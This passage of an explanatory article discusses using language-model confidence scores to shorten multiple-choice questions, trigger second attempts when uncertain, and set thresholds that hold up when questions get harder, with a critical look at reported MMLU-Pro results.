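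Vishwakarma and colleagues also used the sets to shorten questions. They deleted the options outside the set, relabelled the rest from A and asked the model again. With four options, this made no significant difference to accuracy for any of three models on any of three datasets, with changes ranging from −1.2 to +0.8 percentage points. It helped more when questions had many options. With 15 options, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.9% on ToolAlpaca, and Phi-3's rose from 53.5% to 58.1% on MMLU. The method can also do harm, because the model cannot answer correctly on the second attempt if the first step deleted the right option.

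### A second attempt when the first is uncertain

Low confidence can also trigger a second attempt at the full question. Sun (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Inference* with DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. If the entropy of the letter probabilities was too high or the MSP too low, the model received a second prompt containing the question, its previous reply, a statement that the reply had high entropy, and an instruction to start again from first principles.

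| Policy | Questions asked again | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0% | 60.72% |
| Second attempt if uncertain | 61.06% | 84.03% |
| Second attempt always | 100% | 84.35% |

The second attempt corrected 2,912 wrong answers and made 107 right ones wrong. Repeating a random 61% of the questions would have gained about 14 points instead of 23, so the uncertainty scores helped to pick which questions to repeat.

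However, the size of the gain is suspicious. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 14.4% of the history questions right on the first attempt and 74.5% on the second. The first score is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and Sun quotes a score of 56.9% on the same subject for the much older Llama 3 70B. A fault in the first attempt, such as replies in the wrong format, would explain the low score better than a lack of careful thought, and the second attempt may mostly have corrected that fault. Two Qwen3 models gained only about 1 point each, even though Sun's method repeated 57.5% and 65.2% of their questions.

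It is also unclear which thresholds produced the main result. Sun gives them as 0.8 for entropy and 0.6 for the MSP. But with the same MSP threshold, entropy thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 both led to 76.31% of the questions being repeated, so 0.8 must also give 76.31%, not the 61.06% in the main result. Accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.3% across all 16 threshold pairs Sun tried, so this matters more for how many questions the method repeats than for its accuracy.

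### When the questions change

A threshold can stop working when the questions get harder, even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and 5% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones have an MSP close to 0.90. Then 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones are near 0.90, so 2/3 of the answers there are right and 0.90 is the correct threshold for $c = 2$.

On a harder exam, the model gets only 500 of 1,000 questions right. If right and wrong answers each have the same score distribution as before, 25 right answers and 50 wrong ones now score near 0.90. Accepting these 75 answers loses an average of 1 point each. The AUROC hasn't changed, but the threshold is now far too low.

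Recalibrated probabilities have the same problem on harder questions, where 0.67 would now mean a one-in-three chance of being right. Conformal sets also lose their guarantee, because a threshold set on easy questions may exclude the right option more than 5% of the time on hard ones. Measuring how much more would require new grades.

Sun adapted the entropy threshold from ten-option to four-option questions by keeping it at the same fraction of the maximum possible entropy. On 14,042 MMLU questions, accuracy rose from 91.13% to 91.18%, or about seven more correct answers. This adjustment accounts for the number of options but not for the difficulty of the questions. First-attempt accuracy was already 91%, which left little room to test whether the threshold was a good one. It is safer to grade a new sample whenever the questions, the prompt or the model changes.
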